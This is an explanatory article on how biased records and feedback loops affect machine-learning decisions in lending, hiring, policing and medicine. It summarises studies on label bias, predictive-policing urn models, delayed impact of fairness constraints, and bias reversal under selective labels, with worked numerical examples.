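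### A check with simulated lending and admissions

In 2023 Baumann and colleagues ran single-round experiments on artificial applicants generated with their equations, so the true outcomes were known. They tested label bias in a lending scenario and proxy measurement bias in a university admissions scenario. In each, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the biased record and compared its decisions with the true outcomes. The groups were truly equal in both scenarios, so any gap came from the record.

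In the lending scenario, a model given group membership as an input became steadily less accurate as label bias grew, and it underestimated how often members of B would repay. Removing group membership fixed the problem completely, because nothing else in these data differed between the groups, so the model could not learn the false pattern from other features. In real applications, other features usually carry information about group membership, as the admissions study by Islev and colleagues shows.

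In the admissions scenario, group B's test scores were too low by a fixed amount. This bias slightly lowered the accuracy of a model that used group membership, but added no gap between the groups. When Baumann and colleagues removed group membership, accuracy fell further and gaps appeared on every measure they used. These results match the three-band lender with a spare band, and they make a general rule of hiding group membership hard to defend.

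In the lending experiments, equalising true positive rates on the biased labels did not equalise the real rates, which seems to contradict Liao and Naghizadeh. The results differ because a shift in B's underlying score mislabels only people who just qualify, not a fixed share at every score. The constant $k$ therefore no longer cancels, and the file overstates the scores of B's qualified people.

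In the three-band example, suppose the 36 wrong labels are split evenly between B's bottom and middle bands. If only B's top band gets loans, the file shows 80 of 144 repayers approved, a true positive rate of 56 per cent, but the real rate is 44 per cent. A lender that must equalise the rates will match the 56 per cent by approving A's top band and a third of its middle band. The rates are then equal in the file, but the real gap is 11 percentage points. The guarantee for equal true positive rates therefore holds when errors fall at random among B's qualified people, but not when they cluster near the cut-off.

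Demographic parity also passed this test, and in the lending scenario it removed the gaps in error rates as well as the gap in selection rates. Baumann and colleagues attribute part of this to their simple model of the bias as a fixed shift in the score, and expect a less clear-cut result when the mislabelling depends on other features. The result also depends on the two groups being equally creditworthy. When they gave the groups a real difference in repayment, as historical bias does, equal selection rates reduced accuracy and widened the gaps on some other measures. The lender cannot tell from its records which case applies, and therefore whether demographic parity is correcting an error or creating one.

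## How do one round's decisions change the data and the applicants of the next?

A loan decision can change five things in the next round: who applies, the applicants' actual characteristics, the data in their files, which outcomes the lender sees, and the outcomes themselves. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define a feedback loop for each. Their classification covers every loop they found in 24 papers on repeated decisions.

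| Loop | What the decision alters | Case | What the loop feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | Members of B who expect a refusal stop asking for loans | Neither bias directly, but the lender has less data on B |
| Individual | People's real characteristics | Job applicants who expect rejection don't train | Real group differences |
| Feature | The inputs on file | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Proxy measurement bias |
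| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | An employer learns only how the people it hired perform | Neither bias directly, but the data have selective labels |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, which makes default more likely | Label bias |

Pagan and colleagues follow Suresh and Guttag in using "measurement bias" for both faulty features and faulty labels, so the last column separates the two. Whether a default at the higher interest rate counts as label bias depends on what the lender wants to know, as in the example of the clerks who were more lenient with men about deadlines. It counts only if the lender wants to know who would repay on equal terms.

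The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. An applicant who opens several lines of credit may get a better score without becoming any more able to repay, so only a feature has changed. An applicant who finds a better-paid job has become more able to repay, which is a change in the individual. Pagan and colleagues criticize many papers for claiming to model people's qualifications when they model only the recorded features. The distinction matters here because correcting the records would remove a gap that exists only in the data but would leave a real gap in place.

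### The urn model of police patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the clearest mathematical account of the model loop. A single police officer covers two areas, A and B, and each day visits one of them. The aim is to split the visits in proportion to the crime in each area. The record of past crimes is an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each area and one ball for each recorded crime. Each day has three steps:

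1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime there with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add one more ball of that colour.

The area without an officer adds nothing. If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

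$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

When the true crime rates are equal, they cancel, and this probability is B's current share of the urn. The share then has no tendency to move towards one half. It settles at a random value between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

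The longer the starting record, the less chance affects the eventual split of patrols. Ensign and colleagues took starting numbers from police data for Oakland, California, where the two regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If those regions had identical crime rates, the first would still end up with about 62 per cent of the patrols, give or take a couple of points. The old imbalance in the record would persist even though each patrol was equally likely to find crime in either region.

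When the crime rates differ, the gap grows instead. Suppose an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. B's chance of gaining the next ball is now always slightly higher than its current share of the balls, so its share rises. Eventually B gets all the patrols, although it has only 52 per cent of the crime.

Reports from residents weaken this effect because police receive them no matter where officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first Oakland region and 2.82 in the second, so the first should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols. In their urn model, it gets 100 per cent if only officers' discoveries are added to the urn. If reports and discoveries count equally, it gets about 60 per cent. The error is then small, but this result assumes that residents report crime at exactly the true rate in both regions.

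The remedy is to discard some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn and adds a ball for that crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first's. If $p$ is B's share of the urn, the chance that a day adds a ball for B is $p\,\lambda_B(1-p)$, and for A it is $(1-p)\,\lambda_A\,p$. Both chances contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so the record now grows in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever B's current share.

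For example, suppose the officer spends 900 days in B and 100 in A, and finds crime on a tenth of the days in each. The raw counts are 90 discoveries in B and 10 in A. Discarding 90 per cent of B's discoveries and 10 per cent of A's leaves 9 in each. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they weight each response by the inverse of the chance of collecting it.

Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur. In 300 simulated years without the filter, the program's allocations varied greatly from run to run. With it, they stayed around the correct split but were still quite noisy.

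The filter corrects for how often officers visit each area, but not for differences in how they record offences there. If A and B have the same true crime rate but officers record twice as many offences per visit in B, the corrected urn will send two-thirds of the patrols to B. Reweighting by visits cannot remove this label bias.

### Suspicion brings police more data and lenders less

Lending also has a model loop, but suspicion reduces the data in lending, whereas it adds to the data in policing. A bank that suspects a group refuses its members and collects no records of them, so a false suspicion goes untested. In policing, a false suspicion appears to gain support from the new data, because police go to the areas they suspect and record more crime there.

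In the earlier example, the lender had three score bands and a cut-off of 55 per cent, and its faulty records showed B's middle band repaying at 48 per cent when the true rate was 60. Even if the lender now starts to record every repayment correctly, the estimate stays at 48 per cent, because it makes no loans to that band and has no repayments to record. If it had instead overestimated B's bottom band and approved those loans, it would have seen the defaults and corrected the estimate. A cut-off therefore tends to preserve estimates that are too low, although strict selection can also make the few approved members of B look unusually good, which may push later decisions the other way.

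Reweighting, the remedy in the urn model, doesn't work for a lender with a fixed cut-off. In the urn model, the officer has some chance of visiting each area, so rare visits can be given more weight to make up for the visits that didn't happen. An applicant below the cut-off has no chance of a loan, so the lender has no repayment record to reweight.

### What a loan does to a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study how lending changes the applicants' scores, which is a feature loop. In their simulation a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If a person with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, the expected change is

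$$\Delta(x) = 75\,\rho(x) - 150\,(1-\rho(x))$$

which is positive only when the chance of repayment exceeds two-thirds. A refusal leaves the score where it was.

Consider two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, who each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying. The bank lends only when it estimates that chance to be at least 80 per cent. It lends to the applicant from A, whose score then rises by an expected 41 points. It estimates from her file that the applicant from B has only a 75 per cent chance, so it refuses her and her score stays the same. In the next round, the two applicants have different scores even though they were equally likely to repay in the first. Liu and colleagues treat the score as a full summary of a person's chance of repaying, so in their model the new gap in scores is a real difference in that chance. If the score is only a proxy for the ability to repay,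 the refusal has created new proxy measurement bias, even if the original error was in the labels.

More lending does not always raise a group's average score. Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's score against the share of its members who get loans. This *outcome curve* rises while loans go to people with better than a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls, and can end below zero. A bank usually requires a chance of repayment higher than two-thirds, because it loses the whole loan in a default and earns only interest otherwise. Under the assumption that the bank is this strict, lending only to maximise profit never lowers a group's average score.

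Requiring a bank to approve equal shares of two groups can lower one group's average credit score. Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18 per cent of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, equal selection rates led to so many loans to Black borrowers that their average score fell. Equal true positive rates did not lower it, and neither constraint did when a default cost ten times what a good loan earned.

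These results assume that the bank measures scores accurately. Liu and colleagues also prove that a bank which underestimates B's scores lends too little to B, with or without an equal-selection rule. This leaves more room for a constraint to help before it starts to do harm. A constraint that looks damaging in clean data could therefore be useful when the data are biased, so anyone judging it needs to know roughly how large the bias is.

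The results also depend on the assumption that the bank lends only where loans raise the average score. The three-band lender has a cut-off of 55 per cent, below the two-thirds repayment rate at which this happens, and its loans to a middle band lower the average score there by 15 points. Label bias that denies those loans to B therefore prevents this fall in B's average, even though 60 of the 100 people refused would have repaid and raised their scores.

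Liu and colleagues model only one round, reasoning that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's policy. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds on their work with a method for training a model while limiting the harm its predictions later cause, given a measure of that harm.

### When badly served people stop applying

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, analyse the sampling loop. The number of people from group $k$ in the pool follows

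$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\pi_k(t) + \beta_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share who stay for another round and $\beta_k$ is the number of newcomers. People stay more often when the decision maker serves them well. In one version this means that it classifies them correctly, which suits speech recognition or medical tests. For loans and jobs, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may simply stay if they get approval.

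One round's decisions change the next round's applicants through a shared cut-off. Suppose a lender picks the single cut-off that minimises its total errors across two groups, A and B. If A is larger, the cut-off will be closer to the best one for A, so the lender makes more errors on B and more of B's members leave. A then makes up a larger share of the next round's applicants, and the cut-off moves again. Zhang and colleagues prove that once a group's share starts to fall this way, it keeps falling. Requiring equal selection rates or equal false positive rates doesn't prevent this, because either rule still makes each group's cut-off depend on the other's. If the lender could choose each group's cut-off separately, B's size would not affect how well the lender served it, and this feedback would stop.

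B can remain in the pool, although the paper's abstract describes groups vanishing entirely. The pool settles when departures equal arrivals, at $N_k = \beta_k/(1-\pi_k)$, where $\beta_k$ is the number of newcomers from group $k$ in each round and $\pi_k$ is the share of its members who stay. If 100 newcomers arrive from each group in every round, and 90 per cent of A's members stay but only 60 per cent of B's, the pool settles at 1,000 people from A and 250 from B. B's share would go to zero only if its newcomers stopped coming or nobody in A ever left. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the groups start in proportion to their arrivals. The pool then moves towards a single end point, and the group that fares worse in the first round shrinks.

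The supply of newcomers strongly affects the size of each group in later rounds. In a simulation by Pagan and colleagues, new users joined a platform in proportion to each group's share of existing users. The group that the platform served less well fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89.

The lender has to equalise whatever makes people leave to keep groups in the applicant pool in proportion to their arrivals. Equal error rates do this if applicants leave because of errors, but if they leave because they were refused, the lender has to equalise refusal rates instead.

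Withdrawal can also change the true repayment rate among a group's applicants, even if no individual's likelihood of repaying changes. In the three-band example with label bias, the lender refuses 100 of B's 180 creditworthy applicants. If half of those 100 give up and everybody else applies again, the creditworthy share of B's applicants falls from 60 to 52 per cent. Even a lender with perfect records would now find B's applicants riskier on average.

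### How a recording error becomes a real difference in skills

Rejection can also change applicants by reducing their incentive to gain a skill. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model an employer who cannot see whether applicants have a skill and relies partly on beliefs about their group. Applicants decide whether to pay for training based on how much it would improve their chance of getting the job.

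To illustrate this mechanism, suppose a job is worth 10,000 more than the alternative, and the employer hires anyone who is more likely than not to have the skill. On the employer's test, trained people get a high result 30 per cent of the time and a middling one otherwise. Untrained people get a middling result 20 per cent of the time and a low one otherwise. In both groups, training costs 2,000 for 10 per cent of people, 6,000 for 60 per cent and 12,000 for the rest.

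| | Employer hires people with high and middling results | Employer hires only people with high results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if trained | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of the group that trains | 70% | 10% |
| Chance that a middling result comes from a trained person | 89% | 28% |

Both columns are stable. In the left column, most people train, so the employer is right to hire people with middling results, which makes training worthwhile. In the right column, few people train, so the employer is right to reject people with middling results. Two groups with the same abilities and costs can end up in different columns.

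A recording error can move a group from the left column to the right. Suppose both groups start on the left, and the employer's files then list 45 per cent of B's good workers as poor ones. The employer now estimates that a member of B with a middling result has a 49 per cent chance of having the skill, so it stops hiring members of B with that result. Training is then worth only 3,000 to the next cohort of B, and 10 per cent of them train. If someone later corrects every file, the employer still rejects B's middling results, because its originally false belief has reduced training so much that 28 per cent of those results now come from trained people.

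This example has several equilibria only because the employer's standard strongly affects how many people train. If training cost 2,000 for 70 per cent of people, they would train under either standard. The outcome in the right-hand column could not then last, and correcting the files would return B to its earlier position.

Even requiring the employer to hire both groups at equal rates may not restore B's skills. Coate and Loury prove that under affirmative action, groups that start out equal can end up with unequal productivity, and employers then correctly see them as unequal. If the employer meets its target by lowering the standard for B far enough, members of B can get the job without training, so they have less reason to train. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, call this equilibrium patronising and the one where the stereotype disappears benign.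 Their laboratory tests, also described in Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily produced the benign equilibrium. Participants invested more than the theory predicts, so the tests did not settle into the patronising one. These results are mildly encouraging, but a laboratory game is very different from a labour market.

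#### When refusal discourages people and when it spurs them on

Coate and Loury's applicants calculate what training is worth. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, leave the reasons open and simply give each group a chance of being qualified in the next round, depending on whether its members are qualified now and whether the lender accepts them. If $\alpha_t$ is the qualified share of a group, then

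$$\alpha_{t+1} = g_0\,(1-\alpha_t) + g_1\,\alpha_t$$

where $g_1$ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and $g_0$ the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Each is an average over accepted and rejected people, so both depend on the lender's error rates.

Acceptance can help people stay or become qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the leg-up effect. It can also make them complacent, which they call lack of motivation. They assume the lender knows everyone's repayment probability exactly, but the three-band lender's error rates can also go into their equation. Suppose both groups start at 60 per cent qualified. Among qualified people, 90 per cent stay qualified after acceptance and 80 per cent after rejection. Among unqualified people, 30 per cent become qualified after acceptance and 10 per cent after rejection. If the lender's error rates stay fixed,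 group A settles at 62 per cent qualified and group B, which has mislabelled repayments, settles at 46 per cent.

If we swap the numbers, so that rejection makes people try harder and acceptance makes them slack, the same recording error leaves A at 53 per cent and B at 65. The direction of the long-run gap therefore depends on how people respond to acceptance and rejection, which isn't in the lender's files. For loans, the leg-up effect seems more likely to dominate. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in which training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment.

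Zhang and colleagues prove that their model always has at least one equilibrium if the lender's cut-offs change smoothly with the groups' qualification rates. There is exactly one if acceptance and rejection affect people similarly enough, and there may be several otherwise. Even when there is only one, the groups may not reach it. In simulations of jailing decisions based on the COMPAS reoffending data, reoffending rates went up and down indefinitely in 29 per cent of the settings tried when jail reduced later reoffending, but always settled when jail increased it.

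The long-run result of a fairness constraint also depends on which effect dominates. If equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, equal selection rates narrow the long-run gap in qualifications or leave it unchanged when the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged when lack of motivation dominates. If the scores of equally qualified people differ by group, as they do under proxy measurement bias, a constraint can open a gap between groups that would otherwise have become equal.

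#### A gap that neither grows nor closes

In the models so far, a lasting gap requires either unequal treatment or a difference in how the groups respond. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) shows that an unequal start is enough. In its model, a lender uses accurate data and a single cut-off for everyone. People decide whether to become qualified by copying others who seem to be doing well, but only within their own group.

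The cut-off depends only on the average qualification rate of the whole population, and it gives everyone the same incentive to qualify. The rate rises in both groups when qualifying leaves people better off, and falls in both when it doesn't. It stops changing once the average reaches a level at which qualified and unqualified people are equally well off. Suppose that level is 60 per cent and the groups are equally large. Any pair of group rates that averages 60 per cent is then an equilibrium, such as 60 and 60, 70 and 50, or 80 and 40, and nothing moves the groups from one pair to another.

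A temporary recording error could therefore have a permanent effect in this model. If the lender treats B more strictly for a few rounds and B's qualification rate drops, returning to equal treatment restores the average rate but leaves a gap between the groups. Raab and Liu found that the gap closed in simulations where the lender set a separate profit-maximising cut-off for each group, because each group then moved to the same stable rate on its own. They regard complete isolation of the groups as their weakest assumption and expect even a little copying between groups to close the gap.

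#### When a firm loses its ability to judge a group

A group can also lose out permanently although its skills never change. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi assume that a firm is better at judging applicants from groups it has recently hired from. It has fresh results to learn from, and recent hires can help to assess people with similar backgrounds. Skill has the same bell-shaped distribution in every group, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$ and hires those whose expected skill is above $\tau$. The share hired, and the noise in the next round, are

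$$q_t = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\tau\sqrt{1+\sigma_t^2}\right), \qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2 = \frac{1}{(P q_t)^b}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $P$ is the group's size and $b$ sets how quickly more hiring reduces the noise. Noise makes everyone look closer to average, so fewer people clear a high bar. The firm then hires fewer of them and judges the next applicants even less well. In the terms of the two biases, rejection has made B's features noisier.

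If the bar is very high, the only stable outcome is that the firm hires nobody from the group. With a lower bar, there are two stable outcomes. In Baek and Makhdoumi's example ($P=12$, $\tau=1$, $b=1$), a group that starts with a hiring rate above about 4.2 per cent ends up at 6.7 per cent, while one that starts below that ends up at zero. If the firm could judge skill perfectly, it would hire 16 per cent of either group. Smaller groups need a higher initial hiring rate to avoid ending up at zero, because the same rate gives the firm fewer people to learn from.

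The result doesn't depend on applicants being able to improve their skills through effort, though it also holds when they can. The remedy therefore differs from the one in Coate and Loury's model, where B recovers only if its members have a reason to train again. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, the firm could escape the trap by evaluating B's applicants more carefully, or by hiring enough of them in one round to push the noise below the critical level. A small increase in hiring would have no lasting effect, however long the firm kept it up.

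### Loops that narrow a gap

Feedback sometimes removes a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends videos to two groups with the same average interest in them. The platform's data at first understated group B's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a proxy measurement bias. Each round of recommendations produced accurate new information about what people liked, and the platform used it to update its features. This feature loop had almost eliminated the bias after 50,000 steps.

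A credit score that is too low can recover in the same way, through a series of repaid loans. But the borrower first has to get a loan, so scores can recover only for people whom the lender underrates slightly or approves for some other reason. Recovery also requires correct labels. If the lender records some of B's repayments as defaults, each new loan can make the score worse.

The model loop can also reduce errors, but at different rates for the two groups. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the platform started with a useless model and learned only about people to whom it had recommended the video. Its errors on A, the keener group, soon vanished, but its errors on B lasted much longer. They eventually disappeared only because random noise in the features occasionally lifted a member of B over the cut-off, so the platform learned about some members of B without deliberately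 exploring.

Decisions may also change behaviour in a way that opposes the original error, as when rejection motivates people to improve. Pagan and colleagues describe a model in which incidents become rarer at the sites that inspectors visit and more common at the sites they neglect. Ensign and colleagues' urn model leaves out this effect because it holds crime rates fixed. If patrols in B deterred enough crime to bring its true rate below A's, new discoveries would start to shift patrols back towards A, and neither area would end up with all of them.

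## Does bias in past selection always carry forward?

A prejudiced loan officer's records can make a model trained on them more favorable to the group the officer was prejudiced against. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. The more familiar result, where the model repeats the prejudice, is called bias inheritance. Which one occurs depends mainly on what the bank trains the model to predict.

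### An officer who sees more than the file

Suppose 300 people from group A and 300 from group B apply for loans, and all 600 have identical files. The loan officer also meets each applicant and forms an impression that helps predict repayment, but doesn't record it in the file. In each group, 100 people make a good impression, and 80 per cent of them would repay. Another 100 make a fair impression (60 per cent would repay), and the last 100 make a poor one (40 per cent would repay). The officer approves members of A who have at least a 60 per cent chance of repaying, but requires at least an 80 per cent chance for members of B.

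The officer therefore approves 200 members of A, of whom 140 repay, and 100 members of B, of whom 80 repay. Every entry in these records is correct. A bank that trains a model on them finds that people with this file repaid 70 per cent of the time in A and 80 per cent in B, but the true rate is 60 per cent in both. The model overrates both groups because the officer screened out the weakest applicants, and it overrates B more because the officer screened B more strictly.

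Rambachan and Roth prove this for any set of files. Let $\mu_B(x)$ be the average chance of repayment among members of B with file $x$, and let $U$ be the amount by which the hidden information moves one person's chance above or below that average. The officer requires a chance of at least $c$ from A and $c + \tau$ from B, where $\tau$ measures the prejudice. A model trained on the results of approved loans then estimates B's chance of repayment as

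$$\mu_B(x) + E\left[\,U \mid U \ge c + \tau - \mu_B(x)\,\right]$$

where the second term is the average of $U$ among the members of B with file $x$ whom the officer approved. A larger $\tau$ removes the people with the lowest $U$, so the average of those who remain can only rise or stay the same. A's estimate doesn't contain $\tau$, so it doesn't move.

The theorem compares the effects of more and less prejudice, so it does not guarantee that B will score higher than A. A group with a much lower true repayment rate would still get lower scores. The theorem also applies in the other direction. If the officer had favoured B and approved all 300 of its applicants, the model would rate B at 60 per cent and A at 70 per cent.

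The same logic applies in policing, although prejudice there adds records about B. An officer who searches members of B on slight suspicion finds contraband in a smaller share of those searches. A model trained on the results of these searches then rates B as less likely to be carrying contraband.

### Two ways to inherit the bias

The bank could instead train a model to predict the officer's decision. Because the officer approved 67 per cent of A and 33 per cent of B, the model would score A higher than B. Or the bank could keep every applicant in the data and count each refusal as a failure to repay. Rambachan and Roth prove that both models become less favourable to B as the prejudice grows.

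| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Effect of more prejudice against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants | 70% | 80% | B's estimate rises (reversal) |
| The officer's approval | All applicants | 67% | 33% | B's estimate falls (inheritance) |
| Approval followed by repayment | All applicants | 47% | 27% | B's estimate falls (inheritance) |

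In the first row, the prejudice affects only which people are in the data, while in the other two, everyone is in the data and the prejudice affects their labels. Counting refusals as failures therefore turns selective labels into label bias. Each group has 180 people who would repay, but the third model treats 100 of them in B as failures and only 40 in A.

Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that developers of hiring software commonly use past human decisions as labels. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a large company that trained its model to predict which candidates would pass its interviews. The paper argues that a model can overcome some of the prejudice in human decisions if those decisions are noisy enough, but that overcoming all of it takes extreme conditions.

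The third row is common in medicine, where developers often label untested patients as not having the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe the loop this can create. Doctors test one group less often than equally sick patients from another group, so they miss more of its cases. A model trained on these labels then predicts low risk for the group, and doctors who follow the model test it even less.

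Chang and colleagues also work out when the practice does no harm. If the groups have the same features and the same risk at every combination of features, the model can't tell them apart and ranks patients equally well in both. Testing one group less causes no gap if every untested patient was healthy. Under stricter assumptions, there is also no gap if the undertested group has lower risk.

A more careful bank might fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. One method in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) fits a model to the approved applicants and uses its predictions as labels for the rejected ones. In the loan example, this assigns an 80 per cent chance of repayment to the 200 members of B whom the officer refused, although only half of them would repay. This removes the inherited bias, but the estimates stay at 70 and 80 per cent,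 so the reversal is unchanged.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, also use each patient's estimated chance of having been tested to adjust the predictions. However, they assume that the recorded features include every direct cause of the disease, so doctors have no hidden information about it. Under that assumption there is nothing to reverse, because patients with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not a doctor tested them.

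### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theorems with data from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City programme in which police stopped people on the street and sometimes searched them. The data cover 2008 to 2013 and include more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the searches, since these show whether the person had contraband, and limited them to searches of Black people (group B) and non-Hispanic white people (group A).

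They treated age, gender, build, time and place as the recorded features, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as the hidden information. They fitted a model on one part of the data to predict contraband from the recorded features, race and the stated reason. They then applied it to the rest of the data and "undid" every search where the predicted chance of contraband was below a cut-off.

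To vary the prejudice, they set a separate cut-off for each race and moved the two apart. They always kept half the searches, but the share of those that were of Black people rose from 80 to 95 per cent. At each level of prejudice, they trained the three models in the table without the stated reasons and counted how many Black people were in the top half of predicted risk. As the prejudice increased, that number fell for the model that predicted contraband among people searched, but rose for the model that predicted the search itself and for the one that counted people not searched as carrying nothing.

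The simulated officers followed a fitted formula, so they used the hidden information well by construction. The result shows that the effect can appear with realistic features and a finite amount of data, but not whether real officers use what they see in this way.

### What can weaken or undo the reversal

The theorem assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. In the loan example, a moderate amount of label bias would cancel the reversal. If the bank records one in eight of B's repayments as a default, it counts 70 repayments instead of 80, and the two groups get the same estimate. With a higher error rate, B's estimate falls below A's. Rambachan and Roth exclude label bias, which in their police example would mean officers planting evidence on Black people or ignoring it on white people.

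The officer must also have useful hidden information and use it for both groups. An officer who picked 100 members of B at random would see 60 of them repay, and the model would rate B at 60 per cent and A at 70, even though B had faced the harsher selection. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives a hiring example with the same result, in which a model trained only on the women a firm hired understates women's performance relative to men with similar records. Rambachan and Roth prove that the reversal still occurs when the officer's judgement contains random errors, if those errors are unrelated to the hidden information and the outcome and follow a suitable distribution, such as the bell curve. They do not cover officers who judge one group more erratically than the other.

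*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tests for hidden information at a Fortune 500 company that assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. If screeners were good at spotting qualities that the data don't record, applicants who got past strict screeners should have done better than those who got past lenient ones. They did no better, and if anything slightly worse. The screeners never met the applicants and saw little beyond the résumé, so they had little unrecorded information to use. This leaves almost no scope for bias reversal at such a firm, and a conventional model trained on interview results cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 9.4 to 4.2 per cent. Reversal is more plausible where the selector meets people, as bail judges and some loan officers do.

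Even where bias in past selection should reverse in a model's predictions, faulty inputs can outweigh the reversal. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied bail in New York City, where a conventional model learns only from the defendants whom judges released. The model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If the judges were stricter with Black defendants and made good use of what they saw in court, the reversal should have lowered Black defendants' scores. It was either absent or too weak to offset inputs such as prior convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential.

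The reversal also requires a model that can distinguish the groups. In the loan example all the files are identical, so a model without group membership would give everyone a 73 per cent chance of repaying, the share of all 300 approved applicants who repaid, and there would be no reversal. If the files contain more information, the model may be able to infer group membership from them, and the reversal returns. If the files only partly reveal group membership, the effect can go either way. For example, if the members of B whom the officer's prejudice excludes have files typical of group A, the prejudice may change the model's scores for A more than its scores for B.

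#### A fairness rule can bring the bias back

Rambachan and Roth's bank uses its scores as they are, but the bank in Kallus and Zhou's *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) adjusts its cut-offs until both groups have the same true positive rate in its records. Kallus and Zhou prove that if past selection was harsher on B, the adjusted model can still be unfair to B. Their result doesn't depend on hidden information.

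The three-band lender from the earlier sections has correct records, and each group has 40, 60 and 80 repayers in its bottom, middle and top bands. Suppose the lender used to lend to everyone in A but only to B's middle and top bands. It now approves A's middle and top bands, which gives A a true positive rate of 140 out of 180, or 78 per cent. B's records show only 140 repayers, because nobody in its bottom band ever got a loan. To match A's rate in those records, the lender needs to approve B's top band and only about half of its middle band. But 180 people in B would repay, so B's actual true positive rate is about 60 per cent.

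Kallus and Zhou also used the New York stop data, training a model to predict who was carrying a weapon. They set its cut-offs so that it would target 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group, according to the records of past stops. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the figure was still 11 per cent for white people, but 14 per cent for Black people and 20 per cent for white Hispanic people. The reweighting relies on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, people the police stopped resemble those they didn't.

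This does not contradict Rambachan and Roth's simulation, although both used data from the same programme. Past harshness towards B can raise a model's scores for B and also make B's recorded error rates look better than they are. A bank that relies on the scores alone may favour B, while one that equalises the recorded error rates may set B's cut-off too high.

### After the model takes over from the officer

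Bias reversal comes from the officer's hidden information, which no longer affects who gets a loan once the model makes the decisions. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) studies a firm in this second stage. The firm's model, trained on past results, scores unqualified members of B too high, so the firm hires too many of them and earns lower profits the more prejudiced the earlier selector was.

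Jin also compares this model with one that copies past decisions. If hiring everyone would lose money, copying is more profitable once past prejudice exceeds a certain level. At the extreme, the copying model hires nobody from B and breaks even, while the other hires everyone and loses money. An unprejudiced firm can therefore have a financial reason to choose the model that reproduces past prejudice.

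The inflated scores should not last, since the firm now observes the results of its own choices. Li and colleagues give the example of a firm whose model picks 50 theatre graduates when its recruiters would have interviewed only the best five. Training the model on those five alone makes it overrate theatre graduates, but training it on the results of all 50 corrects the error.

No source here compares the three models over later rounds, so the following is arithmetic based on the loan example and ignores chance variation. Suppose 600 new applicants like the original ones apply in each round, and the bank makes 300 loans and adds the new records to the old ones. Because all the files are identical, every loan goes to the group with the higher estimate.

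| What the model predicts | A and B when the model takes over | A and B one round later |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, approved applicants only | 70%, 80% | 70%, 65% |
| Approval | 67%, 33% | 83%, 17% |
| Approval followed by repayment | 47%, 27% | 53%, 13% |

The first model lends to B and finds that only 180 of the 300 borrowers repay, because officers haven't picked out the ones who make a good impression. B's estimate falls below A's, so the next round's loans go to A, whose estimate then falls too. The loans go back and forth between the groups while both estimates approach 60 per cent, and the reversal fades. The other two models lend only to A and count each new refusal as evidence against B, so the bias they inherited grows and their gaps double in a single round. If officers still chose among the people the first model recommends, the records would still describe hand-picked borrowers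 and the reversal could last much longer.

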